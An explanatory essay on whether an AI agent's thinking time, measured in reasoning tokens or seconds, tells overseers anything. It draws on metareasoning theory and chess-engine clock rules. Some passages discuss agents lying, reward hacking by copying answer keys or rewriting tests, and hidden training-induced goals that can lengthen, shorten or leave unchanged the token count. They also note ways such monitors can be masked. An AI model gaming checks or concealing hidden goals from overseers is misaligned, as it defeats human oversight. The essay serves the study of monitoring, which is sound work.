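# What an AI Agent's Thinking Time Reveals to Its Overseers

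## What thinking time is and how much of it an overseer can see

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This text is called its chain of thought, and the word pieces that make it up are called reasoning tokens. The thinking time of a decision is the computation the model does before making it, usually measured as the number of reasoning tokens. In its developer guide, OpenAI says this number ranges from "a few hundred to tens of thousands" for one request.

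An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line, and an overseer is a person or program that checks what the agent does. The obvious way to use an agent's chain of thought is to read it, which works well when possible. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors with access to the reasoning far outperformed monitors that saw only actions and answers. But developers withhold the text from customers, and it may become impossible for humans to follow. It may also be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out or misstates what drove the answer.

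A token count remains usable despite all three problems. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) call it a "lower-bandwidth signal" in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*. They argue that the length of a chain of thought may reflect how complex the reasoning was, even if the words played no part in producing the answer. This argument is theoretical and needs testing case by case, but it explains why anyone would use such a crude measure.

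### Why one decision takes 200 tokens and another 50,000

A language model produces one token of text with each pass through its network, and that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that answers at once has very little room to work: "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through", as Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* puts it. A model that reasons first can write down an intermediate result, use it on later passes, and try something else if it turns out to be wrong. The reasoning normally ends when the model produces a marker that closes it, so its length depends on a stopping habit learned in training.

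That training is mostly reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the final answers, and strengthens whatever reasoning came before the good scores. Long reasoning improves scores on hard problems, so models learn to produce it there. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model of that name used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern across several models, which used roughly 4,000 to 11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles and 20,000 to 61,000 on puzzles that are hard for people.

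Developers can also train models to give shorter responses. *Think When You Need* (2025) describes a training method that rewards brevity where it does no harm. Over one training run, responses shrank from more than 4,000 tokens to fewer than 2,000, while responses under a comparison method stayed around 2,500.

Differences in training make raw counts of reasoning tokens nearly useless for comparing one model with another. In 2025, the open-model developer Nous Research gave many models the same questions for *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*. On a school-competition problem about apples on six trees, a version of DeepSeek-R1 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 268. Both models' sample solutions reach the right answer, 220. A count of 3,000 is therefore routine for the DeepSeek model but would be unusual for gpt-oss-120b. Much of the gap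 is due to style, as gpt-oss-120b writes in clipped phrases and rechecks less. When asked which continent Brazil is on, it restates the question and answers. The DeepSeek model's reasoning includes a double-check, speculation about whether the question is for a school assignment, and the possibility of mentioning the southern hemisphere.

Thinking time also depends on the effort setting, which lets the user or developer tell a model how much to think. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though no single model supports all of them. *CaveBench* (2026) put the same 200 physical-reasoning questions to two models at three settings. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 472 reasoning tokens at low effort, 1,218 at medium and 3,287 at high. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 1,786, 5,280 and 5,773. So a model can use about seven times as many tokens on the same questions at a different setting, and "low" on one model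 can exceed "medium" on another. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a test of how models interpret words like "this" and "here", average token counts never fell as effort rose, but the models' peaks ranged from 1,076 to 7,611.

However, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls the effort setting "soft guidance" and says that Claude models decide on each request whether to think at all. At low effort, they skip thinking on simple tasks. Only a cap on total output is strict. Older models were worse at following instructions about length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 frequently exceeded a token budget stated plainly in the prompt and needed further training to keep to one.

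Several things can move the count without leaving an obvious trace in an overseer's records:

- A sentence in the prompt. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage thinking on that turn.
- A setting that does not mean what it appears to mean. In mid-2026, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* showed that a request for low effort from one of its models actually ran at high effort, with a change due that August.
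- A change of effort partway through a conversation. OpenAI allows this on newer models, but the response goes on reporting the original setting.

An overseer who wants to compare counts therefore has to record the model version, the effort actually in force and the prompt.

Current models can think between tool calls, so an agent's work on a long task yields a separate count of reasoning tokens for each step. Most of these counts are small. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents operating a computer, ten models averaged between 50 and 448 reasoning tokens per action. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic also keep the reasoning from earlier turns in context by default. A model could therefore settle a question in one turn and act on it several turns later with hardly any new thinking, and the count for that action would not include the earlier reasoning behind it.

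### Who gets to see what

A model's developer can read its full chain of thought, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose files are free to download, on their own machines. Some commercial services also return the full text. DeepSeek includes it alongside the answer, and Mistral does the same for some of its models at high effort. An overseer who has the full text can count the tokens directly, and may have to. For example, the open-weight models in *CLASHarness* came without a count of reasoning tokens.

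Customers of the largest American developers get at most a summary of a model's reasoning. OpenAI does not expose the raw text but offers a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and its newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default. All three companies report the number of tokens in the hidden reasoning, since they charge for it.

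The length of a summary is a poor substitute for that number. Nous Research found that for OpenAI and Claude models, the visible text did not get longer as the underlying reasoning did.

Some overseers see only a count of reasoning tokens, which reveals less than a summary. xAI's *Model Capabilities* lists this count for Grok models, but the reasoning itself is available only in encrypted form. Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*, which covers Grok as Google hosts it, lists a field for the count but none for the text. Anyone using a Claude model on its default display setting is in practically the same position.

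The last group has no access to usage data and can measure only how long a reply takes. It includes ordinary users of chat applications and people negotiating with an agent by email.

Even an exact count must be read with care, because providers count reasoning tokens differently. The sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an earlier edition of its guide, shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. Anthropic's example shows 312 out of 348. Google's example lists 297 thought tokens in addition to 171 output tokens, so a monitor built for one method will miscalculate on the other. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more work per answer and reports it all as one total.

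The reported figures have not always been accurate. In 2025 Nous Research found that some services reported more reasoning tokens than the entire response contained, and that Claude's figure covered only the condensed text. Anthropic now says its figure covers the raw reasoning. When a response arrives piece by piece, that figure comes only with the final piece, so a customer who relies on it can judge a decision afterward but cannot interrupt the thinking.

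### Why seconds are noisier than tokens

An overseer can see elapsed time while the model is still working, but in most other respects it is a worse measure than the token count. Suppose a model spends 3,000 reasoning tokens on a decision. That takes 30 seconds on hardware that produces 100 tokens a second, and 75 seconds on a busy server that produces 40. The thinking is identical, yet the 45-second difference is larger than many of the effects an overseer would hope to detect. Morales and colleagues recorded both tokens and seconds in their experiment. They also shuffled the order of their test conditions, which an overseer of a working agent cannot do, so that network trouble or a heavily loaded machine would not mainly affect one condition.

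Tool calls make elapsed time an even worse measure of thinking time. If an agent waits four minutes for a set of software tests to finish, a stopwatch started at the user's request counts those four minutes along with the time spent thinking. The visible answer also starts sooner when a customer chooses not to receive Claude's thinking text, although the model does the same amount of thinking and Anthropic charges the same price.

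*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls the token count "a coarse proxy" for computation, though still the standard measure. A larger network does more computation for each token it writes. OpenAI's researchers point out that this also gives a large model more opportunity to think inside the network, without writing tokens that record it. The safest comparison is between decisions by the same model under the same settings.

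### Three things to read from the count, and which way it should move

Overseers hope to learn one of three things from thinking time. The first is whether a decision was difficult. They expect harder decisions to take longer, so unusually long thinking might show where a task is beyond the agent's ability and a person should review it.

Deception might lengthen an agent's thinking or shorten it. Psychologists have found that people generally take longer to lie than to tell the truth. A liar has to recall the truth, suppress it, and monitor whether the story is convincing. Morales and colleagues applied this idea to language models and found that they spent more tokens when instructed to lie than when told to be truthful. But much of the misconduct that worries developers consists of skipping work. In reward hacking, a model earns the training reward through a loophole instead of doing the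 intended task. It might copy from an answer key instead of solving the problem, or rewrite a failing test instead of finding the bug. In those cases, a low token count is suspicious. Both effects could also occur in a single decision. An agent could take a quick shortcut and then work for a long time to make the result look honest, and its total token count might look ordinary.

The third hope is to detect conflict between goals, for example when a user asks for something that the developer's instructions discourage. A model that weighs the request against the instructions might think for longer, but one with a firm rule about which comes first might finish almost immediately, and the conflict would not show in the count.

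Difficulty also makes the other two readings, deception and conflict, harder to infer from thinking time. An honest answer to a hard question can easily take longer than a lie about an easy one. An overseer might instead learn something about deception or conflict from the residual, the difference between the actual thinking time and the time expected for that kind of decision.

### Scoring a signal with AUROC

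Researchers often use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge whether a count separates one kind of decision from another. If lies are the positive cases and honest answers the negative ones, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie has a higher count than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

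If three lies take 900, 1,400 and 4,000 tokens, and four honest answers take 300, 700, 1,000 and 2,000, there are twelve ways to pair a lie with an honest answer. The 900-token lie is longer than two of the honest answers, the 1,400-token lie is longer than three, and the 4,000-token lie is longer than all four. The lie is therefore longer in nine of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A tie would count as half. AUROC depends only on order, which suits token counts because their distribution has a long tail, and a few enormous values can shift an average a lot without changing the ranking much.

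An AUROC well below 0.5 is also informative. If shortcuts usually take fewer tokens than honest work, "more tokens" might score 0.25 as a sign of cheating, and "fewer tokens" would then score 0.75. But the overseer has to know the direction in advance, because a monitor that flags long reasoning will tend to rank these shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work.

AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the positive cases are. In the example, an alarm set at 1,300 tokens catches two of the three lies and wrongly flags one of the four honest answers. At those rates, if an agent lies once in a thousand decisions, the alarm will flag about 375 honest decisions for every lie it catches.

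## What thinking time depends on in theory

An ideal agent would think for exactly as long as thinking was worth the time. Computer scientists developed a theory of this long before reasoning models existed. The theory is useful to an overseer mainly because it shows how many different things can make an agent think longer.

In 1968, I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose what to search based on how much the search would probably improve its move. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a general theory of metareasoning, which means deciding what to think about and when to stop. They treat a computation like any other action, with benefits and drawbacks. The benefits are indirect because thinking by itself changes nothing in the outside world. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, notes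 that computations have value only "through the alteration of actions".

### The value of a further thought

The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from a further piece of thinking, minus its cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula for it that amounts to this:

VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − cost(c)

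Here c is the computation, such as checking one step of a proof, and b is what the agent believes before doing it. V(b) is the expected utility of whichever action looks best given those beliefs, where utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The agent's beliefs after the computation are b′. The agent can't know beforehand what it will find, so E averages over the possible findings, weighted by their probability. The last term is the time, energy or money the computation uses, measured in the same units as utility.

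The agent should do the computation with the highest value, then reassess. When no computation has a positive value, it should stop and take the action that looks best. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a book chapter by Russell and Wefald, says a computation is worthless if its benefit doesn't justify the time it takes, or if it can't change what the agent does. An agent that would take the same action whatever it found out has no reason to think, even if the decision is very important.

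The formula uses the agent's own utility. An overseer usually knows what the agent was instructed to pursue and can use that to estimate how much thinking a decision warrants. If the agent is pursuing something else, the estimate will be wrong.

### A sure 10 or a gamble on 16

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. Option A is worth 10. Option B is worth either 0 or 16, with equal chance, and thinking would reveal which. If the agent acts at once, B is worth 8 on average, so it takes A and gets 10. If it thinks first, half the time it discovers that B is worth 16 and takes it, and the other half it takes A, for an average of 13. Thinking is therefore worth 3, minus whatever the agent gives up by spending time on it.

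If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten, the gain from thinking rises from 3 to 30. An agent for which thinking reduces the payoff by 5 would have acted at once before, but will now think first. With the original payoffs, an agent acts at once if thinking reduces its payoff by more than 3. It also acts at once if it already knows whether B is worth 0 or 16, because it has nothing to find out.

Greater skill can lead an agent to think for more time or less. Suppose the agent's reasoning gives the right verdict on B only three times in four. A favorable verdict then makes B worth 12 on average instead of 16, and the gain from thinking drops from 3 to 1. At an accuracy of 62.5% or less, even a favorable verdict leaves B worth no more than 10, so thinking gains nothing. A weak reasoner should therefore give up early on a problem that a better one would work through. An even better reasoner might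 see at a glance what B is worth, and it wouldn't think for long either. An ideal agent spends the most time on problems that it can solve only with effort, so a very short chain of thought could mean that the problem was far too easy or far too hard.

Finally, the agent might have a hidden reason to prefer A, perhaps a habit from training, that makes A worth 20 to it. B is worth at most 16, so nothing the agent could learn about B would change its choice, and it takes A immediately. An overseer who believed A was worth 10 would expect the agent to think first and might notice that it didn't.

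Hidden goals don't always shorten thinking. In the table below, only A's value to the agent changes, and B stays as it was.

| Value of A to the agent | Choice without thinking | Gain from thinking, before cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.5 |
| 6 | B | 3 |
| 8 | either | 4 |
| 10 | A | 3 |
| 14 | A | 1 |
| 20 | A | 0 |

The agent gains most from thinking when A is worth 8, the same as B's average. If thinking lowers the agent's total by 1, it is worthwhile only when A is worth between 2 and 14. Suppose A is officially worth 1, so an honest agent would take B without thinking. A hidden bonus of 7 raises A's value to 8, so the agent stops to think. In the earlier case, the hidden bonus of 10 made the agent skip thinking because it raised A's value above 14.

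A hidden goal can also leave the count unchanged. Suppose thinking reduces the agent's payoff by 4, and a hidden dislike of A makes A worth 6 to the agent instead of 10. The gain from thinking is 3 with or without the hidden goal, which is less than the 4 it takes away, so the agent acts at once in both cases. It takes A if it has no hidden goal and B if it has one.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that the pattern in the table is general. If an option whose value the agent knows is added to any decision of this type, the values of that option for which further thinking is worthwhile form a single interval. If the interval isn't empty, it contains the expected value of the best of the other options. So a hidden bonus that moves an option's value into the interval will start the agent thinking, and one that moves it out on either side will stop it. An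 overseer can't predict which will happen without knowing roughly where the option's value was before the bonus.

### From whether to think to how long

In the example, thinking happens all at once. A chain of thought has thousands of steps, and after each one the model could go on or stop. Hay and colleagues describe this situation as a metalevel decision process, a sequence of choices about thinking that precedes the choice of what to do. The state of the process is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far. In each state the agent either does another computation, at a cost of c, or stops and takes the option with the highest expected value given those results. If it does N computations before stopping, its expected return is

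E[−cN + max μᵢ(S)]

where S is the state in which it stops, μᵢ(S) is the expected value of option i given the results in that state, and "max" picks out the best option. The optimal policy is the rule for choosing computations and stopping that makes this return as large as possible.

N is the theoretical counterpart of trace length, the number of reasoning tokens in one chain of thought. Hay and colleagues proved that under the optimal policy, the average N is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain by learning everything relevant without taking any steps of thinking. In the worked example, it is 3. If each step reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01 (c = 0.01), an ideal agent will take at most 300 steps on average, and possibly far fewer. Multiplying the stakes by ten raises the limit to 3,000.

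Thinking time also depends on the value of a known alternative. In one problem that Hay and colleagues analyze, the agent knows one option's success rate, λ, while the other's could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can simulate the unknown option as often as it likes before choosing, but each simulation subtracts c from its payoff. An ideal agent runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. If a success is worth 1 and c is 0.001, the limit is 247 simulations when the known option works half the time and 87 when it works nine times in ten.

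Thinking time also depends on chance, even when the decision stays the same. Hay and colleagues give the example of a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. The agent simulates the uncertain option to find out which. A simulated success and a simulated failure cancel exactly, and if each simulation carries a suitably small penalty, the agent continues until one tally leads by two. More than half of runs end after two simulations, but successes and failures can keep alternating, so no number of simulations is guaranteed to be enough. An agent with the same goals and the same decision could finish almost immediately on one run and take many times as long on another, so a single long trace is weak evidence of anything, even for an ideal agent.

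An agent working through a long task also has to decide when to think. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates this with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. You choose a room and then open one box. If you pick the box blindly, the rooms are equally good. If you can peek into the boxes after entering, the room with five is better because you have more boxes to choose from. The value of a choice therefore depends on how much thinking the agent expects to do afterward. An agent could sensibly think very little about an early step that keeps its options open, and an overseer who looked only at that step would underestimate how carefully the agent made the whole decision.

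### Why no agent follows the rule exactly

Working out the best way to think is itself a hard problem. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company that has a few hours each night to improve the delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much any amount of time spent on each city would save. With five hours, the best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, the best plan is to spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. One extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't find the best allocation by slightly adjusting a reasonable one.

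Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this allocation problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve it in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Choosing which of several actions to evaluate is at least as hard, even if the agent can examine each action only once and every possible value is −1, 0 or 1.

Lin (2015) found in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* that, for a broad class of planning problems, deciding when to plan is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. This result looks more encouraging, but Lin still calls the exact solution impractical. To find out whether a calculation is worth doing, the agent may have to do the calculation. It would also have to decide how long to spend deciding, which is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. Sezener argues that in many settings perfect metareasoning would do worse than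 none at all, because the agent would arrive at the same action after more computation.

Practical systems therefore approximate, usually by evaluating each computation as if it were the last one before acting. This is called the myopic or one-step approximation. It fails when a single step is useless by itself. Suppose that in the worked example it takes two steps to find out what B is worth, each step reduces the payoff by 1, and the first step only sets up the calculation. A myopic agent calculates that the first step would lose 1 and gain nothing, so it acts at once and gets 10. An agent that looked two steps ahead would get 13 − 2 = 11. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule favors more thinking, the optimal policy does too, so a myopic agent can stop too early but never too late.

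The shortcut can still be useful. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the single-step assumption "untenable in general", yet their metareasoning program comfortably beat a standard search program at Othello while examining significantly fewer positions.

An agent can also learn when to stop. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) had a program learn a weighted mixture of the one-step value, the value of perfect information and the cost. On a task in which the agent gathers up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting yes or no, the learned rule never fell more than 5.19% short of the optimal policy. It beat the myopic rule by 7% to 36% wherever the optimal policy called for more than one observation. Training can therefore produce a nearly optimal stopping rule, at least in a problem small enough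 for researchers to calculate the optimal one.

### How close trained language models come

De Sabbata and colleagues tried to train language models toward the ideal directly. They had a model write four chains of thought for each question. They scored each chain by how much it raised the log probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. They then trained the model on the chains that scored above the average for their question, and repeated the process five times.

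With this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 63.5% of questions right using an average of 146 tokens. The same model got 61.9% right using 215 tokens after a comparable training method that considered only correctness. The trained models' reasoning was up to 50% shorter on questions that the original model could answer without reasoning.

Unlike the theoretical value of computation, this reward counts every question equally, so nothing in the training encourages a model to think longer when more is at stake. The same is true of any training that only marks answers right or wrong.

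*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to stakes. Seven models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for the whole exam. In one version, each question showed a randomly assigned score between 1 and 15 points. An ideal agent would spend more of its budget on questions worth more points. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens that models spent on it was 0.00 in the 5-question exams, 0.04 in the 10-question exams and 0.11 in the 20-question exams, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

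The order of the questions did matter. Models mostly worked through them in the order given and used fewer tokens on later ones, with a correlation between position and tokens of −0.17 in the shortest exams and −0.48 in the longest. Harder questions received more tokens, but this correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.11 as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues concluded that the models reacted to difficulty once they had started a question rather than planning for it. When told to plan their token budget, the models spread tokens more evenly but didn't direct them to the valuable questions.

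The seven models were five open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so stronger models might do better. Exam points are also an artificial stake, and a model that ignores them might still think longer before deleting a customer's database. But an overseer shouldn't assume that a long trace means the model recognized an important decision. Because of the order effect, an agent given a list of tasks may also think less about the ninth simply because it is ninth.

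Models fit the theory better on question difficulty and the penalty for thinking longer. They use more tokens on harder questions, and in *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, token counts rise roughly exponentially with difficulty. They also use more tokens at higher effort settings, and raising the setting works much like lowering the penalty.

Models are much less reliable at stopping when more thinking no longer helps. For an ideal agent, new information can't make a decision worse on average, because the agent can ignore it. But *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that continued reasoning can turn a model's correct answer into an incorrect one. The extra thinking then has negative value even if the tokens are free. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher effort settings often produce much more thinking but only small gains in accuracy,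 and *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking in general as a failure of metareasoning.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) added an explicit step in which the agent chooses what work is worth doing. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, this beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. The improvement suggests that the agents had not been allocating their computation well on their own.

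The theory is more useful for listing what might affect how many tokens a model spends on a decision than for predicting the number, which it does poorly. Difficulty, skill and cost clearly affect the count, though stakes may matter less for today's models than they would for an ideal agent. Habits that the theory doesn't include, such as working in order, also affect the count.

### What an overseer would have to hold fixed

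To infer a hidden goal from thinking time, an overseer would need to know that the other causes hadn't changed. Suppose an overseer suspects that training left a purchasing agent biased toward one of two suppliers. The overseer could have the agent choose between their offers many times, then swap the suppliers' names and repeat the runs. The prices, delivery terms, order of the offers, model version, effort setting and the rest of the prompt would stay the same. Many runs are necessary because thinking time varies even when the decision is the same.

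If the counts differ consistently, the names make some difference to the agent, but this doesn't prove it has a hidden goal. The model might have read that one supplier was close to bankruptcy, in which case the name changes what the agent knows and how much it has left to work out. The overseer would have to rule this out, perhaps by checking what the model knows about each company. If the counts are the same, the agent could still be biased, since a hidden preference can change the choice without changing the value of thinking. In this test the choices would probably be more informative than the counts, because an agent that sticks with the same supplier when the better offer moves to the other one reveals its bias.

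An overseer usually has only one run of a decision and can't repeat it under controlled conditions. The overseer can instead examine the residual, which is the difference between how long the agent thought and an estimate of how long an honest agent would have thought. But any error in that estimate also becomes part of the residual and looks just like the effect of a hidden goal. Even with a perfect estimate, the overseer would need some idea of how the agent's options compared to know whether to worry about a decision that took too long or one that was too quick.

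## How chess programs and chess players spend their clocks

Programs that play board games had to decide how long to think well before reasoning models existed. They are a useful test case for an overseer because a programmer has written down the rule for spending time, and the overseer can use a deeper search afterward to check how hard each position was. Reasoning models lack both advantages, because they learn when to stop during training and people may disagree about how hard their tasks are.

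In many games, each player has a fixed amount of time for all their moves and loses if it runs out. The simplest plan for a program is to divide the time left by the estimated number of moves remaining. With 30 seconds and an estimated 71 moves left, it spends about 0.42 seconds on the next move. An observer who sees only the clock learns nothing about the position, because the program spends as long on an obvious move as on a difficult one.

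### Rules for thinking longer

In *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Baier and Winands (2015) tested rules that improve on simple division. The programs they studied choose a move by playing out thousands of simulated games from the current position, giving more simulations to moves that have done well so far. When time runs out, the program plays the most-visited move, meaning the one that started the most simulations.

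Three of the rules extend the search when the planned time is up. The "unstable" rule does so if the most-visited move is not the one with the best results, the "close" rule if the top two moves have similar numbers of visits, and the "behind" rule if the program's estimated chance of winning is low. A fourth rule, "stop", ends a search early when the second most-visited move is unlikely to catch up with the first.

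Baier and Winands tested each rule in five games, playing 5,000 matches per rule in each game. The Go program played against a different program, GNU Go, and won 25.5% of matches when it used simple division. In the other four games, each program played a copy of itself that used simple division, so a rule that made no difference would win about 50% of matches.

| Rule | Go (25.5% without it) | Connect-4 | Breakthrough | Othello | Catch the Lion |
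|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 33.6% | 54.9% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Close | 32.6% | 58.7% | 53.1% | 50.0% | 57.4% |
| Behind | 29.9% | 55.8% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Stop | 39.1% | 65.0% | 58.2% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the "behind" rule had no clear effect in three of the games. The gains from the "stop" rule were large. In Go, the program needed 49 seconds per game to match the rule's 30-second results when it spent the same amount of time on every move.

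To check why the rules worked, Baier and Winands also built a copy of the program for each rule that spent the same average time on each turn but ignored the rule's condition. In Connect-4, the copy of the "behind" program won 55.3% of its games, about the same as the original. This rule worked best when the program thought longer whenever its estimated chance of winning was below 60%. That is nearly always true early in a game, when the sides are about level, so the rule mainly moved time to the opening. An observer who assumed a long think meant the program was losing would often have been wrong.

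The "close" rule did respond to individual positions. In Catch the Lion, a small relative of Japanese chess, it won 57.4% of games, while the copy that imitated its timing won only 50.1%. The rule gained nothing in Othello, where Baier and Winands suggest that the two leading moves may often be equally good, or too hard to tell apart with a little more time. So a long think might mean that the choice hardly matters.

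Sometimes an overseer also can't tell from the clock which rule caused a long think. At their best settings in Go, the "unstable" and "close" rules each extended the search by 150% of the time already used, so a program with both rules would take the same extra time whichever one was triggered.

### When the leader can't be caught

The "stop" rule compares the leading move's margin with the number of visits the runner-up could still gain. The program ends its search when

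n × (time left ÷ time spent) × p < visits to the leader − visits to the runner-up

Here n is the number of simulations so far, and p is the program's estimate of the share of the remaining simulations that will go to the runner-up.

Suppose a program has run 10,000 simulations in 10 seconds and has 5 seconds left. The leading move has 6,000 visits and the runner-up has 2,500, a margin of 3,500. At the same speed, the program can run about 5,000 more simulations. The safe version of the rule sets p to 1, which allows for all of them going to the runner-up. Since 5,000 is more than 3,500, the search continues. If p is set to 0.5 instead, only half of the remaining simulations, about 2,500, are assumed to go to the runner-up. That is less than the margin, so the search stops.

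The best value of p was 0.4 in Go, 0.9 in Connect-4 and 0.2 in Catch the Lion. In the example, the program would stop with the values for Go and Catch the Lion, but not with the value for Connect-4.

Stopping early helps only if the program uses the saved time well. In Go, a program using the safe rule alone won 25.3% of games, no better than with simple division, because the saved time accumulated toward the end of the game. When Baier and Winands also doubled the planned time for each move, so that earlier moves could use the expected savings, the program won 36.7%.

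Under this rule, an observer who knows all the settings can estimate the leader's margin from the time the program took to move. If the program planned to search for 15 seconds at a steady speed, used the safe version, and moved after 12, the margin must have been about as large as the number of simulations that would fit in the remaining 3 seconds, which is a quarter of those already run. If p was 0.5, the margin would be only about an eighth of those already run. An observer who doesn't know the planned time can't calculate the margin. Even the exact margin shows only how strongly the search favored one move, not whether the move was good.

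### How Stockfish adjusts its time

Stockfish (2025), a free chess program that plays far better than any human, uses more elaborate rules. It searches one move deep, then two, and so on. After each round it recalculates how long the whole search should take by multiplying the planned time by three factors:

- The first depends on whether the evaluation, the program's score for the position, is falling. It is 0.58 if the score is steady and rises to a maximum of 1.68 if the score drops by a fraction of a pawn.
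- The second depends on how long the current best move has been in the lead. If it has led for more than eight rounds, the program allows less than half as much time as for a newer leader. This factor is also 36% higher if the search for the previous move ended with a settled choice, so the time for one move partly depends on the move before it.
- The third counts recent changes of the best move. With a single processor thread, one change in the latest round raises it from 0.99 to 2.84. The change counts half as much after each further round.

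A separate limit caps every search at about 6.7 times the planned time. The table shows how these rules change a planned time of 10 seconds if the previous move's search had settled when it ended.

| | Best move long settled | Best move just changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation steady | 5 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Evaluation falling sharply | 15 seconds | 67 seconds (the limit) |

If Stockfish searched for more than a minute, an observer could infer that it had probably both switched to a different move and lowered its evaluation of the position. A 15-second search could mean that the evaluation fell sharply while the chosen move stayed the same, or that the move changed a few rounds of search earlier while the evaluation held steady.

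Some thinking times are unrelated to how hard the decision is. When Stockfish has only one legal move, it may still search for up to half a second. According to a comment in the code, this limit is for "a better viewer experience".

The timing rules also change between versions. *Dev Builds » 20250525-1903* (FauziAkram, 2025) replaced the abrupt switch after eight rounds with a smooth curve. *Dev Builds » 20260426-0735* (FauziAkram, 2026) replaced the curve with a simpler calculation, after more than 270,000 test games had shown no meaningful loss of strength. Another rule lets Stockfish stop early when nearly all of its search has gone into a single move, and *Dev Builds » 20260415-1803* (mstembera, 2026) made that rule gradual too. An observer who knew the normal times for one version would have to check them again for the next, even if the program played equally well.

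Hardware can also distort the times. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250224-1815* (2025) describes a search that took more than a second to cover 512 positions, too few to trigger the program's regular check of the clock. Lc0's *PR1195*, a design document for the chess program Leela Chess Zero, calls direct measurements of search speed noisy and smooths them using earlier moves.

### Half an hour on the first move

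In *Stockfish time management*, Berger posted a game from July 2024 in which each side had two hours, plus ten seconds per move. Stockfish spent 28 minutes and 22 seconds, almost a quarter of its two hours, on its first move, then advanced its king's pawn two squares, one of the most common openings in chess. It had used half of the two hours by move 7 and 73% by move 11. Berger reported seeing quite a few similar games.

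The starting position isn't critical, and many first moves are about equally good. Berger suspected that the developers had tuned Stockfish on games that start from unbalanced positions, where thinking for a long time early on is more likely to help. Another forum user, JacquesRW, replied that a biased selection of games was not enough evidence and suggested testing the idea on Stockfish's public testing system.

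Stockfish's code supports at least part of Berger's explanation. With its 2025 settings, the program would allot a little over five minutes to the first move of such a game, with a maximum of 28 minutes and 39 seconds. If the 2024 settings were similar, the search ran almost to the limit. Near-equal moves could contribute to this, because the program adds time whenever one overtakes another as the best move, whether or not the choice matters.

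Stockfish spent the most time on its first move, more because of how its developers set up the program than because the move was difficult. An observer who treated thinking time as a measure of difficulty would have concluded that the first move was the hardest. Training could give a reasoning model similar habits, such as deliberating for a long time at the start of every task, and these would be harder to identify because no one could look up the rule behind them.

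### Thinking on the opponent's time

Chess programs can also search while the opponent is deciding, which players call pondering. The program predicts the opponent's next move and works on its reply. If the prediction is right, it has already done much of the search when its own clock starts. Stockfish plans 25% more time per move when this option is on, and it can reply at once if it has already searched long enough when the opponent plays the expected move.

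The record of Berger's game appears to show the effect. Whenever Stockfish's opponent, a program called Crafty, played a move Stockfish hadn't predicted, the record seems to give the predicted move. It does so 12 times from move 13 to move 43, and Stockfish took at least 47 seconds to reply each time. Crafty apparently played the predicted move on the other 19 moves, and Stockfish replied to nine of those in two seconds or less.

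Crafty spent 96 seconds on its 27th move. Stockfish answered in one second, but the record shows that it had searched 33 levels deep, three more than in its previous search, which took 48 seconds. It had almost certainly done most of that search while Crafty was thinking. Someone who looked only at Stockfish's clock would have underestimated how much computation went into the move.

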